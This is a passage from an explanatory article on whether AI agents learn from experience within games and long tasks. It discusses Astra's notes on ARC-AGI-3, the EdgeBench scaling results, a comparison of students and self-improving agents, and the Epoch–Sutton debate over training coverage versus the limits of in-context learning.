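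### Working out the rules from play

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It wrote down where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which refers to changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. In other notes, it tracked the state of the game by recording the turn number, the player's position and the direction the player was facing.

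With a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, and later a model of how the patrols moved. Another of its programs compared predictions with what happened. Gemini had written rules to work from when it wrote code world models for Lehrach and colleagues, but Astra had to infer the rules from its own actions.

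A player that checks its program against its own games tests the rules in the situations where it wants to use them. This makes it easier to avoid the problem Aguilar Martín described, in which recordings of random play never reach the situations that matter. ARC-AGI-3 also makes this kind of learning easier than many other games do, because its games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In Slay the Spire or Earthborne Rangers, an unlucky card can follow a good decision, so one observation may be misleading.

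### Learning curves over many hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI brand Doubao, describes a benchmark broader than any of these game benchmarks. It has 134 tasks in six families. Eight of the tasks are games that differ from run to run, so an agent can't simply repeat moves that worked before. Each task runs for at least 12 hours, and some extended runs go beyond 72. Human experts would need an estimated 57.2 hours per task on average.

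The researchers analysed about 38,000 hours of such work and concluded that learning from an environment follows a scaling law, a regular mathematical relationship between how much experience an agent gets and how well it performs. Researchers had previously found such laws for pretraining, where models improve predictably with more data and computing power.

The EdgeBench results came out on 2 July 2026, the day after Epoch reported that models didn't improve at Earthborne Rangers. The two results are compatible, because a smooth average over 134 tasks can include some on which agents learn nothing. EdgeBench tasks also give feedback designed to help agents improve during the run, whereas players of Earthborne Rangers have to discover for themselves which objectives count. A coding or research task can give an agent a score every few minutes, while a bad choice of deck may show its effects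 only at the end of a long playthrough.

A study with people found a larger gap. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, a Japanese digest of a paper by Yingying Guo and four colleagues, reports that 32 students played 709 matches in three competitive games. The researchers looked at how players chose their moves, since two players with the same win rate may play very differently. Over roughly ten matches, most students shifted from moves with the largest immediate gain towards moves that brought gains later. The measures of behaviour improved for 29 of the 32.

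Four AI agents designed to improve themselves were assessed with the same measures, and their improvements were brief and often interrupted. The agents reflected on their games, but Guo and colleagues conclude that their main limitation was difficulty turning those reflections into reusable changes in behaviour. In earlier experiments with short games, models had failed to act on correct statements they had just made, and the same difficulty appears to extend here from one match to the next.

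### Missing training or a limit of the method

Epoch interpreted its July results as evidence that AI systems are still limited by the range of tasks they have trained on. It thought that focused training would probably improve play at Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that AI companies had not made this a priority.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees a limit in the method itself. He argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models have no proper way to learn from experience while they work, and that a different kind of system will be needed. If he is right, any gap that developers fill will leave countless others. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* starts from a similar observation, that new tools and problems keep appearing and no fixed set of training data can cover them in advance, but it treats today's agents as already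 able to learn in the environment to some extent.

The disagreement is partly about where learning takes place. A model's choice of action $a$ in state $s$ can be written as

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers set in training and $m$ for everything in the model's context, including notes from earlier games. Training changes $\theta$. In EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3, the model learns only by changing $m$, and if someone deletes the notes and the conversation, it is back where it started.

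The strongest version of Sutton's position now looks wrong, because learning through $m$ was enough for Astra to master unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, and for several models to improve over ten playthroughs of a complicated board game. A weaker version remains plausible, because although notes can hold a rule such as "remove threats first", much of an expert's skill consists of quick judgements about thousands of situations, which are hard to write down. AlphaZero acquired such judgements by changing its network over millions of games. No experiment has yet shown a language model mastering a complex game as well through its notes alone.

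Comparisons of how much experience humans and machines need can easily mislead if they ignore what each learned beforehand. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses the familiar example of a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers train self-driving systems on billions of miles of data. The post attributes to the researcher Steven Byrnes the argument that this gap shows much better algorithms must exist. Byrnes replied that this was not his argument, and agreed that the comparison is unfair because the teenager also has years of life experience. A language model that picks up a new card game in ten attempts also has earlier experience to draw on, because its pretraining included text about many other games.

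Epoch's explanation fits the improvement since July, but it is very hard to disprove. If a model fails at a new game, one can say that its training didn't cover such games, and if a later model succeeds, that its training now does. Developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check either claim. "Coverage" could also mean different things. A company might have trained a model on Earthborne Rangers itself, on many other board games, or on long office tasks that reward careful notes. Only the first would mean that the new learning scores reflect familiarity with the game. The other two would mean that training had taught the model something about how to learn.

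Researchers could run a fairer test with an open model. They could train several copies on different numbers of games, exclude one complex game from all the training, and measure the learning score on that game. If the score rose with the variety of the training games, developers could improve learning during play without changing the basic method. If it stayed near zero however many games they added, Sutton's argument would be considerably stronger. SPIRAL, a first step toward such a test, found that practice in three small games improved play in some others, but it measured how well the models played those games, not how quickly they improved.
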